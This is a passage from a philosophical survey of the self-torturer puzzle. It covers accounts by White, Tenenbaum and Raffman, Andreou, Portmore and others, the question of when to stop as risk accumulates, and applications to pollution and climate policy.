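White's own objection would apply even if defenders of plans could explain why the self-torturer must stop at 25. He imagines a self-torturer who doesn't make a plan and assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad. Instead, the man takes the money every week and ends up at 1,000, wishing he had never agreed to wear the device.

He has obviously gone wrong somewhere, but he hasn't broken a plan, because he never had one. Quinn's rule is about when an earlier strategy still binds, and Bratman's is about when it is irrational to abandon an earlier intention, so neither applies to him. An explanation of why it is irrational to go to 1,000 should cover everyone who has the self-torturer's preferences and knows the relevant facts, but these rules cover only people who planned ahead.

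White argues that the self-torturer's main mistake was not his failure to make a plan. White imagines a second man who also makes no plan and also assumes that he will stop in time, but who does stop at a reasonable setting. The second man may deserve some criticism for not deciding in advance, although White finds it hard to say exactly what the criticism would be. But he has avoided the main mistake, the one that left the first man in agony, without having made a plan.

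The second man's behaviour is also ordinary. Tenenbaum and Raffman give the example of someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing will never prevent her from finishing the memo, but hours of it will. People in this situation usually don't set a time to stop, but they often go back to work early enough to finish. If that is rational, a self-torturer can stop rationally without a plan.

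White's objection therefore seems to show that plans can't fully explain the self-torturer's mistake. But it doesn't count against Carlson's method for choosing a stopping point. White himself uses that method in a view on which the self-torturer should act as if he had made a reasonable plan, whether or not he did.

Planning can still be a good idea despite this objection. White accepts that making a plan is sensible practical advice for someone who wants to benefit from the offer without ending up in agony. Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that the self-torturer may make a plan and act on it, and that doing so could be prudent if, for example, he would rather not think the decision through again every week. They deny only that he has to make a plan, or that he is never allowed to reconsider it.

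## Can stopping be rational without a best stopping point?

A self-torturer who stops at 300 without ever having made a plan seems to have acted sensibly, even though he has turned down a payment he wanted and can't say that 300 was the best setting. If stopping there is rational, the reason must lie outside the comparison between 300 and 301.

### Writing a book

Tenenbaum and Raffman look for that reason in the way people carry out ordinary projects. They describe someone who is writing a book and suggest that five things are true of her:

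1. She has to work on the book many times in order to finish it.
2. She could have skipped any one of those times and still finished.
3. She would often rather do something else, because working at that moment is so unlikely to make a difference.
4. If she did something else every time she preferred to, she would never write the book.
5. She would rather work at every opportunity than not write the book at all.

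The writer is in much the same position as the self-torturer. Each short break seems worth taking, just as each payment does, but if she takes every break, she ends up with a result she would have given up all the breaks to avoid.

Tenenbaum and Raffman call an aim like hers a vague project. It takes many actions over time, but no single one is necessary for success. How good the book has to be and how soon she has to finish it are also vague.

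An aim that isn't vague in this way can still leave a person free to choose when to act. Suppose you want to buy milk on the way home and will pass seven shops. You can stop at any of them, but if you have passed six, you must stop at the seventh. Tenenbaum and Raffman think the writer never reaches a point like the seventh shop, where one more second of delay would keep her from finishing the book.

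One Sunday afternoon, a writer puts down the newspaper and goes back to work, only because she wants to finish her book. After finishing it, she realises that she could have read one more article and still finished. She is unlikely to regret going back to work, and Tenenbaum and Raffman do not think it was irrational.

### How a pattern can be irrational when no act in it is

Their explanation starts from the familiar principle that rational people take the means they believe necessary to their ends. The writer must therefore do enough writing over the whole period. She doesn't have to write at any particular moment, because no particular moment is necessary. But she could never do enough if she always had to do what she most wanted to do at each moment. So she must also be permitted to write sometimes when she would prefer to read the newspaper.

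This permission does not let her keep typing when she could be rescuing someone she loves from a burning building. It also lapses if the project becomes hopeless. If she is dying with only a few pages written, the book gives her no reason to spend her last hours writing.

If she never uses her permissions, she will have no book and will have been irrational. But she won't have gone wrong at any particular moment, since at each one she could have taken another short break and still finished. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of actions can be irrational even if none of the actions in it is. They call this top-down irrationality.

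Decision theorists often assume, without stating it, that a course of action is rational only if every step is the best thing to do at the time. Tenenbaum and Raffman quote Paul Weirich, who does state it, using the example of swimming the English Channel. According to Weirich, a person should swim it only if starting, continuing at each moment and finishing are each the best thing to do at the time.

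Tenenbaum defended top-down irrationality at greater length in a 2020 book. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, a blog post about the book, he imagines listening to the radio while baking a cake. Early on he clearly has enough time left to bake an acceptable cake, and later he clearly doesn't. But he could always listen for a millisecond longer, so no combination of cake and radio is best. People often aim for "enough" of something, which economists tend to explain by the limits of human minds. Tenenbaum thinks even an unlimited mind could not maximise aims like these, because they have no maximum.

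A defender of standard choice theory can object, as Elson did, that this is only the heap paradox and that some moment must be the last safe one. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that if the writer cannot know which moment it is, it has no bearing on whether she acted rationally. That seems hasty, because people can allow for a danger without knowing where it lies. Suppose the writer values the book as much as 10,000 minutes of reading, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that reading for another minute will make her lose the book. Her expected loss from that minute is worth 10 minutes of reading, so she should go back to work. To resist this argument, Tenenbaum and Raffman would have to deny that any single minute makes her lose the book, which would leave her nothing to assign a probability to.

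### Why it matters that he knows about the series

On their account, the self-torturer has two vague projects: to live a relatively pain-free life and to make enough money. The first permits him to refuse payments, and taken alone it would permit him to refuse them all, but then he would fail at the second. He must therefore take the money for a while and stop before the pain gets too bad. He acts rationally if he stops at any setting where both his pain and his money are acceptable.

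Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the self-torturer's preferences are puzzling only because they seem sensible, and that they seem sensible because most people would not give up a relatively pain-free life for any amount of money. This is their reply to the possible objection that Quinn described the self-torturer's preferences but said nothing about his projects.

The amnesiac self-torturer, who takes each offer for the only one, turns the dial through the same settings without seeming irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman can explain the difference. On their account, a vague project permits someone to turn down what he would otherwise prefer only if he knows three things:

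- He will face several choices of the same kind.
- If he always chooses the same way, the project will fail.
- No single choice will make it fail.

The amnesiac should take the money each time, because he knows none of this and so has no permission to refuse. The original self-torturer does know it, so he is permitted to refuse at many settings, and his mistake is never refusing.

The same conditions apply to Barry and his single injection. Because he is not in a series, he must accept. If scientists were running similar experiments all over his university, he would be in a series and could refuse.

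White objects that this leaves out when the permission applies. Suppose a nuclear power plant near your office is leaking radiation, and the authorities advise everyone to leave for a few weeks. You are writing an article, which is a vague project, and you could easily write it at home. Staying at the office would probably shorten your life considerably, so it would be absurd to stay, even though you would be working on a vague project there.

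This suggests a modest rule that an agent should choose an option that would substantially help an important project over one that would make no appreciable difference to any project. Under this rule, the self-torturer could never refuse a payment, because each one helps him get rich and no single step makes an appreciable difference to his pain. White thinks Tenenbaum and Raffman need to explain why the rule holds in the power plant case but not in the self-torturer's.

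They might reply that the writer needs permission to stay only if leaving every time would ruin the article. It wouldn't, because she can work just as well at home. Always taking the money, by contrast, would ruin the self-torturer's chance of a relatively pain-free life. This reply distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't settle when the self-torturer should use his permission.

Portmore also complains that Tenenbaum and Raffman tell the self-torturer only which whole series of choices would be acceptable, when he wants to know whether he may advance this week. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he needs no further guidance, because knowing when to stop is just a matter of using the permission to stop before it is too late.

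They also don't offer a formula for weighing pain against money. They imagine Harry, who wants as much money as possible and a life with no pain. Once he learns about the dial, he must revise at least one of these aims, since he cannot achieve both. But reasoning about how to achieve his aims may not tell him which one to change, or how.

### Terrible, good and great

Andreou's tea drinker swaps cups until she has one that she likes less than the first. Her preferences are circular, like the self-torturer's, but only he ends in disaster. Andreou develops an explanation of this difference in her book *Choosing Well* (2023), which Budolfson and Thoma (2024) both discuss in *Preferences*.

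People prefer some options to others, but they also judge each option in itself as terrible, good or great. Andreou calls these levels appraisal categories, and she holds that a rational person must not end up in a lower category than they could have reached. All the cups of tea are good, so the woman does nothing seriously wrong by going round the circle. The self-torturer could have stopped at a great setting, so he must not end up at a terrible one.

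To follow this rule, the self-torturer has to stop at some setting even though he prefers the next one. Andreou accepts that this is what restraint means for someone with cyclic preferences.

The rule has to apply to the whole series. Thoma points out that the boundaries between the categories are vague, and that no single step takes the self-torturer from a setting that is definitely good to one that is definitely only okay. If he applied the rule to one step at a time, he would never find a reason to stop.

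Tenenbaum and Raffman use a similar idea against MacIntosh, who thinks someone with cyclic preferences can rationally follow them from one pair of options to the next. That person might end up with something they would gladly trade for what they had at the start, but MacIntosh regards this as a consequence of their preferences, not a mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer also regards some outcomes as clearly unacceptable, and that a list of his preferences between pairs leaves this out.

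### Would an ordinary ranking do the same work?

Budolfson replies that standard choice theory can explain the categories. If every setting has a value, and the values rise to a peak and then fall, the great settings are those near the peak. In Elson's model, which peaks at setting 10, one could call settings 8 to 12 great, setting 5 good and setting 16 terrible. The values would then explain why stopping at 10 is better than stopping at 16, without a separate principle.

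This shows that a defender of standard choice theory can accept Andreou's categories, so they are not evidence against the theory. But the explanation assumes that each setting has a value, which Andreou need not accept. Someone can be sure that 300 is great and 1,000 is terrible without being able to rank every setting in between. The two views also give different advice in Elson's model, where standard choice theory requires the self-torturer to stop at exactly 10, while Andreou would let him stop anywhere from 8 to 12.

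Budolfson thinks this freedom goes too far at the lower end. Andreou's rule seems to permit the self-torturer to stop at 8, because 8 is in the top category. But at that point each step is still making his life better, and he can't yet tell that he has reached the great settings. Budolfson suggests that stopping there may be irrational.

Thoma questions the categories for a different reason. If rules of rationality may apply to a whole series of choices, a rule about preferences alone can prevent the disaster. Thoma's example is the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which comes from the theory of tournaments and forbids choosing a covered option. Option A covers option B if a person prefers A to B and also prefers A to every option that they like less than B.

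The chooser from the earlier worked example shows how this works. He prefers the higher of two settings when they are less than 100 apart, and the lower when they are 100 or more apart. Compare 0 with 199:

- He prefers 0 to 199.
- He prefers 199 to the settings from 100 to 198, and to those from 299 up.
- He also prefers 0 to all of those settings.

So 0 covers 199 and, in the same way, every higher setting. No setting from 0 to 198 is covered. The rule therefore forbids him to end up anywhere above 198, including at 1,000, and it does not refer to anything terrible.

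The rule protects this chooser from disaster, but it also lets him stay at 0 and earn nothing. For someone with more ordinary preferences, Thoma expects the permitted settings to be those in the top category. If they weren't, either the preferences or the categories would probably be mistaken.

Thoma doesn't conclude that only preferences matter. People usually form a preference between two options by thinking about what counts for and against each, such as the pain and the money, and they can do this badly. Whether their choices are rational should then depend on the concerns behind their preferences. Thoma suspects that the same argument undermines Andreou's use of categories.

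### The plan he could have made

White tries to keep the benefits of plans without requiring anyone to make one. On his view, the self-torturer may advance from 300 to 301 only if he could reasonably have made a plan at the start that included that step. White tentatively uses Carlson's method to decide which plans are reasonable. If that method gives 300 as the stopping point, the self-torturer must stop there, but if it gives 350, he may go on.

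White thinks the self-torturer's mistake is to compare each setting only with the one just before it. Each new setting then looks fine, because the setting it is compared with has risen too. Someone making a plan at setting 0 would ask whether all the extra money was worth all the extra pain. White holds that the answer still matters later, even if the person never asked the question.

He states a general rule for such cases. A person should not do something now if all of the following are true:

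- At some earlier time, she knew enough to make a plan covering the present.
- Some of the plans she could have made then would have been unreasonable.
- She knew these two things, or should have known them.
- Of the plans she can still carry out, every one that includes the act would have been unreasonable, and at least one that excludes it would have been reasonable.
- Nothing relevant has changed in a way that she could not reasonably have foreseen.

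If plans for different periods conflict, the plan for the longest period takes priority.

One objection to the rule is that it seems made up for this one puzzle, because nobody consults an imaginary plan before deciding whether to walk the dog or make coffee first. White gives two reasons why people seldom need to. First, they often could not have planned in enough detail. A week ago, for example, he could not have planned how much time to spend on today's email. Second, when they could have planned, the rule usually leads to the same decision as looking at the present situation. For example, the reasons to make coffee first are the same this morning as they were last night.

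A more serious worry is that White's self-torturer must take account of money he already has and pain he can no longer undo. People normally do better to ignore such sunk costs and consider only the future. White answers with a case in which ignoring the past seems wrong.

Suppose you have promised to buy someone milk on your way home. The milk isn't urgent, so if the nearby shop happened to close early, you would not have to go out of your way to get it. But if you miss the shop's normal closing time because you went for a beer with friends, you ought to go to the only open shop, even though it is just as inconvenient. You did nothing wrong by having the beer, but you could not reasonably have planned to have it and then go home without the milk.

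White thinks this is because you are responsible for the whole sequence of choices and must be able to justify it. The self-torturer is responsible for a sequence too. When he turns the dial from 399 to 400, he also completes an advance from 0 to 400. He cannot justify that advance if he would rather be at 0 than at 400.

The milk example shows that White's rule has a use outside the puzzle. But the example involves a promise to another person, who would have a complaint if you broke it, while the self-torturer harms only himself. Portmore makes a related point about a self-torturer who is at 900 and does not care whether going to 901 would have been part of a reasonable plan. If rationality is only a matter of how well a person's options serve his preferences, as Quinn assumed, it is hard to see why a plan the self-torturer never made should count against a step he prefers.

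White's rule may also be no use to someone who has gone much too far. White finds it unclear whether a plan to go to 998 would have been more or less unreasonable than a plan to go to 999. In such cases, he thinks the plans available at the start no longer matter, though the rule might still apply to plans the person could have made later.

### A better option that one ought not to take

Portmore keeps Quinn's assumption about preferences. In a draft dated December 2018, he accepts that advancing always serves the self-torturer's preferences better than stopping, and still denies that the self-torturer ought always to advance. He gives three reasons why an act might not be what a person ought to do:

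- The act is not an option for her, because she has no control over whether she does it.
- It is an option, but it would prevent her from doing something better.
- It is an option and would not prevent anything better, but she can do it only "by responding inappropriately to her reasons".

The solution depends on the last of these. Portmore argues that people have obligations only because they can respond to reasons, so it would be strange if someone could meet an obligation only by using that ability badly. For example, suppose a daily multivitamin does make people live longer, and believing this would benefit you. Portmore denies that you ought to form the belief if you could reach it only by mistaking a correlation for a cause.

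He then imagines Quintin, who resolved not to go past 50 and has now reached it. Quintin might accidentally knock the dial to 51, but he cannot control whether that happens, so it is not an option. He could also turn the dial deliberately, but he would then have to reconsider his resolution because of the temptation he made it to resist.

Portmore thinks that Quintin has a decisive reason not to advance past the setting where he resolved to stop, as long as the resolution was permissible and nothing relevant has changed. A change in how he ranks his aims could be relevant, but the self-torturer's ranking never changes. Portmore even accepts that if Quintin could take a pill that would cause him to advance, he should take it, because setting 51 is better for him. But Quintin cannot decide to advance without responding badly to his reasons.

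This would not help someone who never made a resolution, so Portmore also requires the self-torturer to make one when it is needed. A setting counts as acceptable if he prefers stopping there both to staying at 0 and to ending at 1,000. He should keep advancing until another step would risk taking him past all the acceptable settings. Before he takes that step, he must choose an acceptable setting and resolve to stop there. Until then, a vague intention to stop in time is enough.

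Portmore can therefore explain what went wrong for White's man who makes no plan and ends up at 1,000. The man went wrong every week he advanced after he should have made a resolution.

It is less clear when a resolution becomes necessary. Portmore reasons that the man must have needed one because he ended up in agony. But another man might have behaved in exactly the same way up to setting 300 and then stopped without a resolution. If only the first man needed a resolution at 300, the two must have differed at that point, for example because the first was less able to stop. Without such a difference, Portmore is judging them by what they did afterwards.

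Portmore defends the rule against reconsidering mainly by appealing to intuition. Many people would agree that giving in to a temptation defeats the point of resolving to resist it. But Tenenbaum and Raffman see nothing wrong with someone who plans to stop at 25 and stops at 26, so they probably would not share the intuition in this case.

### At setting 300, with an offer to go to 301

Suppose that 300 and 301 are both acceptable, and that the self-torturer has made no plan or resolution. The four accounts would judge his position as follows:

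| Account | May he go to 301? | What must he do? | What has gone wrong if he reaches 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague projects | Yes, and he may also stop | End up with enough money and bearable pain | He never used his permission to stop, though no single step need have been irrational |
| Appraisal categories | Yes, and he may also stop, if both settings are in the top category | Avoid ending up in a lower category than he could have reached | He ended up at a terrible setting when he could have had a great one |
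| Plans he could have made | Only if a reasonable plan could have included the step | Refuse any step that no reasonable plan could have included | He took steps that he should have refused |
| Resolutions | Yes, and he should, after first making a resolution if he needs one | Make a resolution in time and keep it | He failed to make a resolution when he needed one, and kept advancing |

All four accounts allow him to accept if the offer is a one-off choice, as Non-Segmentation requires.

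If the self-torturer had resolved to stop at 300, only Portmore's verdict would change. Portmore would then require him to stop, and objects that White's rule could still let him go on. White's rule depends on whether a reasonable plan could have included 301, whatever he actually decided. Tenenbaum and Raffman would let him change his mind, and so would Andreou's rule about categories, as long as he still ended up somewhere acceptable.

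The accounts also differ in how much they help him stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman can tell him at 300 that he may take one more payment but must stop before long, and they can tell him the same at 301 and 302. If he keeps taking one more payment and putting off stopping, he can go much too far without ever taking a step they would forbid. Andreou's categories have the same weakness, because their boundaries are vague.

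On White's account, the self-torturer can learn that a particular step is forbidden only if he can find a limit to what it would have been reasonable to plan. Spacing the settings further apart, as Carlson proposes, helps when the self-torturer's preferences are unclear, but how far apart they need to be may also be vague. Portmore avoids the problem by letting the self-torturer choose any acceptable setting as his limit, but the self-torturer still has to recognise one and choose it before he has passed them all.

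## When should one stop if the limit shows only once it is passed?

Budolfson doubts that anyone at setting 0 could tell which settings are good places to stop. The weekly trials let the self-torturer feel every level of pain, but he can't learn from a short trial what it is like to live with that pain permanently. He has never been rich either, so he would be weighing one unfamiliar condition against another.

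### Going on until it is clearly too far

Budolfson recommends what he regards as common sense. The self-torturer should keep going up one setting at a time until he can tell he is past the best one, and then stop. He doesn't need to choose a stopping point at the start, and he may have to go through much of the series before he has enough evidence to stop.

This advice suits gradual harm because a mistake that is hard to notice is also small. If one stretches the curve in Elson's model so that it peaks at 300, the self-torturer has 32.5 units at the peak. He loses less than 1 of them by going on to 330, about a tenth of them by 360, and nearly all of them by 450. At one step a week, he reaches 360 more than a year after the peak and 450 almost three years after it. He can never undo the extra pain, but he has a long time to notice it.

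The self-torturer is more likely to notice if he uses his weekly trials to compare his present pain with the pain of a year ago, not with last week's, and asks whether the year's payments were worth the difference.

### A number drawn in secret

Budolfson compares the self-torturer's ignorance to that of a player in a game. Someone secretly draws a number from 1 to 1,000, each equally likely. Every day the player can stop and keep his winnings, or stay in. If he stays in on day *n* and the number is higher than *n*, he wins $10,000. Otherwise he loses $100. The player can't know in advance when to stop, so Budolfson advises him to stay in until he first loses.

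The advice works because the loss is so small. Call the loss *L*, and suppose that the player has not lost by the morning of day *n*. The number must then be one of the 1,001 − *n* numbers from *n* to 1,000. One of them, *n* itself, would cost him *L*, and each of the others would earn him $10,000. His expected gain from staying in is therefore

[10,000 × (1,000 − *n*) − *L*] ÷ (1,001 − *n*)

This is positive only if 10,000 × (1,000 − *n*) is greater than *L*. The left side shrinks every day, so once staying in isn't worth it, it never will be again. The table compares a player who stops at that point with one who stays in until he loses. (Neither plays on day 1,000, when a player who has not yet lost is certain to lose.)

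| Loss | Last day worth playing | Average result of stopping then | Average result of playing until the first loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 999 | $4,994,900 gain | $4,994,900 gain |
| $1 million | 899 | $4,045,500 gain | $3,996,000 gain |
| $5 million | 499 | $1,247,500 gain | nothing |
| $10 million | none | nothing | $4,995,000 loss |

Budolfson's advice to go on until you can tell is good only when going too far costs little. With a loss of $100 it is exactly right, and with a loss of $1 million it is still nearly as good as the best policy. With a loss of $5 million it brings no gain on average, and with $10 million it is ruinous, and the player should refuse to start.

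Even the best policy can be dangerous. A player who faces a loss of $5 million and stops after day 499 still has a 49.9% chance of hitting the number by then. The calculation also treats every dollar as equally valuable, so a player who would go bankrupt from the loss should stop sooner or not play.

A run of safe days should not reassure the player. Each safe day rules out one more possible value for the number, so his chance of losing rises from 1 in 1,000 on the first day to 1 in 501 on day 500 and 1 in 2 on day 999.

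The game is easier than the dial in one respect, because the player learns that he has reached the limit as soon as he loses, whereas the self-torturer gets no such signal at the peak. A dial on which the pain stayed mild up to some unknown setting and then suddenly became unbearable would better match the versions of the game in which losing does more harm.

### The same small risk at every step

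Some series have no limit to find, such as a smoker's cigarettes if each one carries the same small, independent risk. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this the stochastic hypothesis about smoking and contrast it with an incremental hypothesis, on which each cigarette does a little damage that builds up. They make no claim about which is scientifically plausible.

If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 at every step, the chance of getting through *n* steps safely is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The total risk grows like this:

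| Steps | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Many people would accept the risk in the first row and refuse the one in the last. Yet standard choice theory allows no stopping point in between if the stakes are fixed. Suppose that each safe step earns $10,000, and that a disaster ends the series and costs *D*, but leaves earlier winnings alone. A step is worth taking if 0.999 × $10,000 is greater than 0.001 × *D*, which is true whenever *D* is below $9.99 million. Nothing in this comparison changes from one step to the next, so the chooser should take every step or none. (If *D* is exactly $9.99 million, any number of steps is equally good.)

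The totals support the same conclusion. Ten steps yield an average of about $99,500 at a 1% risk, and a thousand steps yield about $6.3 million at a 63% risk. In both cases the chooser receives about $100,000 for each percentage point of risk, so if the short series is worth taking, the long one is too.

Tenenbaum and Raffman think this goes wrong in everyday cases. A parent could skip the child's car seat on one short trip only if she were willing to skip it on every similar trip. A driver late for a meeting could speed slightly only if he would always speed in similar circumstances, and he knows that doing so for long enough would almost surely end in disaster. They also mention the debate about body scanners at US airports, where each scan carries a small, separate risk. Experts often suggest that frequent fliers and flight crews should perhaps choose a pat-down instead, even though they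 face the same choice each time as someone who flies once a year.

The car seat is the weakest of these examples, because most people would advise never skipping it anyway. The scanner is harder for standard choice theory to handle. If a scan and a pat-down are equally unpleasant for everyone, a pilot has no more reason than a tourist to avoid any particular scan. Caring about the total risk seems reasonable, but under the theory a chooser can act on that concern only if it changes the value of the next step.

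This can happen if the stakes change. A few days before *Do we have Vague Projects?* appeared, Chappell pointed out that a few steps can be worth taking even if a larger number are not, because each additional dollar is worth less than the last.

The chooser may also have more to lose as his gains build up. Suppose that a disaster takes away all his winnings as well as costing him *D*. After *n* safe steps he has $10,000 × *n*, so another step is worth taking only if

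0.999 × 10,000 > 0.001 × (10,000*n* + *D*)

The right side now grows with every step. If *D* is $9 million, he should stop after 99 steps with $990,000, having run a 9% risk of disaster. If *D* is $5 million, he should stop after 499 steps with $4.99 million, having run a 39% risk. If he can lose only his winnings, he should go on until he has $9.99 million.

So a person can rationally take a risk early on and refuse the same risk later. A smoker who quits when her life becomes more valuable to her and a gambler who stops when he is ahead both fit standard choice theory. Tenenbaum and Raffman openly assume that the stakes are constant, and their objection still applies to people for whom that is true. It is unclear how many such people there are, since few people's lives stay the same through a thousand repetitions.

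### When the damage shows only later

In the cases so far, the chooser learned at once that a step went wrong. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) studies cases in which he finds out only after a delay. For example, the melting of the Greenland ice sheet may speed up dramatically above some temperature. The effects take so long to appear that nobody knows whether the world passed that temperature in the 1970s or has yet to reach it.

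According to Liski and Salanié, economists have usually assumed this difficulty away in one of two ways. Some models treat the limit as unknown but let the planner find out immediately on crossing it, as in the number game, so if nothing has happened yet, the planner knows the limit has not been crossed. Other models give the catastrophe some chance of happening at every moment, depending on the current state of the system. It is then bound to happen eventually, and the planner learns nothing from past good luck. Liski and Salanié's model falls between these two. Their planner has to consider the probability that an earlier step has already set off a catastrophe, which they call the legacy of the past.

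The legacy shrinks as time passes without a disaster. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a step crossed the limit, and that crossing it creates a 10% chance of disaster each year. After one year without a disaster, the chance that the step crossed the limit is still 47%. After ten such years it is 26%, and after thirty it is 4%.

The pace of the steps therefore matters as well as their number. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, compare two people who have reached the same level. One rose early and has barely risen since, so surviving this long is good evidence that the limit is still ahead. For the other, who rose sharply only recently, survival is almost no evidence of this. Someone who goes up a step every week keeps adding new risks before the old ones have had time to appear, which makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

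It is less obvious what a person should do about a large legacy. Liski and Salanié compare the level at which the planner would stop if the result of every step appeared immediately with the level the planner would aim for if a catastrophe were certain to come.

If the level at which catastrophe is certain is higher, greater worry about the past makes the planner less cautious, because the gains will probably end soon anyway and the planner may as well enjoy them. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe the same reasoning in a note about their smoker. If she may already have cancer, and smoking can't make it worse, another cigarette has less chance of doing harm.

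If that level is lower, greater worry calls for more caution. In a pandemic, a planner who puts great weight on saving lives may order an early, strict lockdown, so that hospitals will be less overwhelmed if they are already heading for collapse. No new risks arise during the lockdown, and the old ones fade. The planner can then let infections rise again, eventually to or beyond the level at which the lockdown began.

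The choice between fatalism and a pause thus depends mainly on whether holding back would make the catastrophe less severe. Stopping also need not be final. Quinn's self-torturer can stay at a setting for as many weeks as he likes before advancing again, and if his device did its damage slowly, waiting would let him find out how much harm his current setting does.

### What trials, warnings and turning back are worth

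A trial is most useful when the harm is gradual and the chooser can undo the trial. Trials longer than the self-torturer's weekly ones would partly answer Budolfson's doubt, since a month at setting 300 is closer to living with it than a minute is.

A hidden limit is different, because testing a new level may mean crossing it. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) studies someone who draws on a reserve, such as a fishery, that will change irreversibly if it falls too low. Each new low brings income and information about the limit, but also risks reaching it. While the reserve stays above its previous low, it can't tip, and the person learns nothing more about where the limit is. A trial that only repeats levels already tested therefore can't show how far it is safe to go.

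When the same independent risk recurs at every step, a trial step exposes the chooser to that risk like any other. A run of 500 safe steps is evidence about the next one only if he doesn't already know the risk, and even then it is perhaps weaker evidence than he would think. With a risk of 1% a step, 500 safe steps in a row would happen less than 1% of the time, so he can be fairly sure the risk is lower than that. But with a risk of 1 in 1,000, they would happen 61% of the time, and another 1,000 steps would still end in disaster more often than not. If harm comes late, even this evidence makes the steps look safer than they are, because some of them may have done damage that has not yet appeared.

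A warning is worth more when the loss it prevents is larger. Suppose a player in Budolfson's game hears a reliable alarm on the morning of the day he would lose. He can then play until the alarm sounds and earn $4,995,000 on average. The alarm is worth only about $100 to him if the loss is $100, but about $3.75 million if the loss is $5 million. If the loss is $10 million, he should refuse to play without the alarm, but with it the game is very good for him.

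False alarms matter less when the possible loss is large. Suppose the player could respond to an alarm by sitting out one day and giving up that day's payment. If he could lose $5 million, he should sit out even if the alarm were wrong 99 times out of 100, because a 1% chance of losing $5 million costs him $50,000 on average. If he could lose only $100, he should ignore any alarm that was right less than 99% of the time.

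A warning also has to come early enough. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) compares the time between a warning and the crossing with the time it takes to decide what to do and the time it takes to carry out the decision. Action that is too weak or too late fails to prevent the change. A week's notice may be enough for a self-torturer who decides alone, because he can stop in the same week. A month's notice may be useless to someone who needs three months to decide and act, unless he can still reverse course after crossing. There is no reason to wait for a warning before taking a precaution that has no downside.

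Pain that increases gradually is a warning, although a faint one at first, while a single unlucky cigarette may do harm without any warning. Liski and Salanié illustrate the cases in between with a skater on ice that gets thinner away from the shore. When the first crack appears, the skater can still turn back as long as the ice holds. Their planner is worse off than the skater because the planner can observe only the catastrophe itself.

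Budolfson's advice would be much safer if the self-torturer could lower the dial. He could go past the peak, notice, and return, having suffered only some extra weeks of pain. Elson likewise says someone past the peak should stop "and retreat if possible", though Quinn's rules forbid retreat. A partial refund would have a similar effect in the number game. If the player could recover 90% of a $5 million loss, he would be risking only $500,000. He could then play until day 949 instead of day 499, and his average gain would rise from about $1.25 million to $4.5 million.

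Turning back can sometimes help even after someone has crossed a limit. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, analyse systems that drift slowly past a point where a runaway process begins. Such a system can still recover if the drift reverses soon enough. The safe overshoot is inversely proportional to the square of the time spent beyond the threshold, so staying there twice as long cuts it to about a quarter. Someone who goes only slightly too far therefore has more time to return.

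Reversal can't repair a disaster that a single step has already caused. On the stochastic hypothesis, a smoker also has no accumulated damage to undo, so stopping is enough to prevent any further risk. But the danger may come from staying at a high level rather than moving up to it. If every week at setting 300 carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, someone who stopped moving up and stayed there would face a 63% risk over the next 1,000 weeks. He would have to go back down to avoid it.

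## Can a company or a society be in the self-torturer's position?

In a 2006 paper that she summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreou argued that pollution can become ruinous even when nobody's interests conflict. People usually blame dangerous pollution on conflicts of interest, in which each polluter gains and everyone else is harmed, but a group whose members agree about everything can also pollute ruinously, in the same way that the self-torturer ends up in severe pain.

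### A community without conflict

Andreou's example is a community that wants to be healthy but also enjoys luxuries whose production or use releases carcinogens. One more day of these luxuries, or perhaps even one more month, brings great rewards and makes no significant difference to anyone's health, but many years of them make people ill. If the community always prefers another month, but would rather have gone without the luxuries than become ill, its preferences are cyclic.

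Ending competition, whether by merger or agreement, would therefore not be enough to end the trap. Suppose two firms make the luxuries, and neither cuts production because it fears losing customers to the other. A merger would remove that fear. But the merged firm would still have to decide each month whether to stop producing, and another month of production would be as rewarding and seem as harmless as before.

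Andreou's argument assumes that each step is negligible, which is less plausible for a large group than for one person. Suppose that a month's production raises each resident's lifetime risk of cancer by 1 in 100,000. No resident would notice, but a city of a million people would have ten extra cancers on average, which its government has good reason to count. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, makes a similar point about nuclear engineers. An engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, even if it may be irrational to worry about the same chance of killing one. A group can therefore often detect harm in a step that seems harmless to each member.

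### Governments and the climate

Elson applied the puzzle to climate policy in March 2026, in the University of Reading article where he said he would stop at £50,000. He starts with an example from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who imagines driving a gas-guzzling car for fun. The drive gives some pleasure and does no meaningful harm, so many people conclude that climate change is a problem for governments, not individuals.

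Elson replies that governments face the same temptation. If Britain raised its aviation taxes slightly, a regional airport might close and people would lose their jobs, while the climate would hardly change. Voters can make much the same argument against a rise in fuel tax. Elson thinks it is a mistake to judge each policy on its own, just as it is with each turn of the dial. He also considers the climate a harder problem than the self-torturer's, because the self-torturer gains only money, while much of the world's food, energy and medication currently depends on fossil fuels.

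He advises keeping to the agreed target, even though it is somewhat arbitrary. A limit of 2°C of warming, for example, could have been slightly higher or lower.

The British example only partly fits the self-torturer puzzle. One country's tax makes little difference partly because warming depends on emissions that build up over many years, and partly because other countries produce most of those emissions. Under a world government, only the first reason would remain.

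Elson's advice is easier to defend for a group of countries than for one person. Tenenbaum and Raffman saw nothing wrong with a self-torturer who plans to stop at 25 and stops at 26. But if one country slightly exceeds an agreed limit, others may do the same, and they may never agree on a new one. The countries therefore have a reason to keep the old target even if a slightly different one would have been just as good.

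### Four situations that are easy to confuse

A series of tempting steps can end badly for several reasons, and Quinn's puzzle illustrates only one of them. Suppose a family owns a lake and the only workshop on its shore. Each barrel of waste they tip into the lake saves them $10,000 and makes no visible difference to the water. They always prefer to tip one more, but they would rather have a clean lake than the savings from a thousand barrels. The family is a single chooser with cyclic preferences, like the self-torturer.

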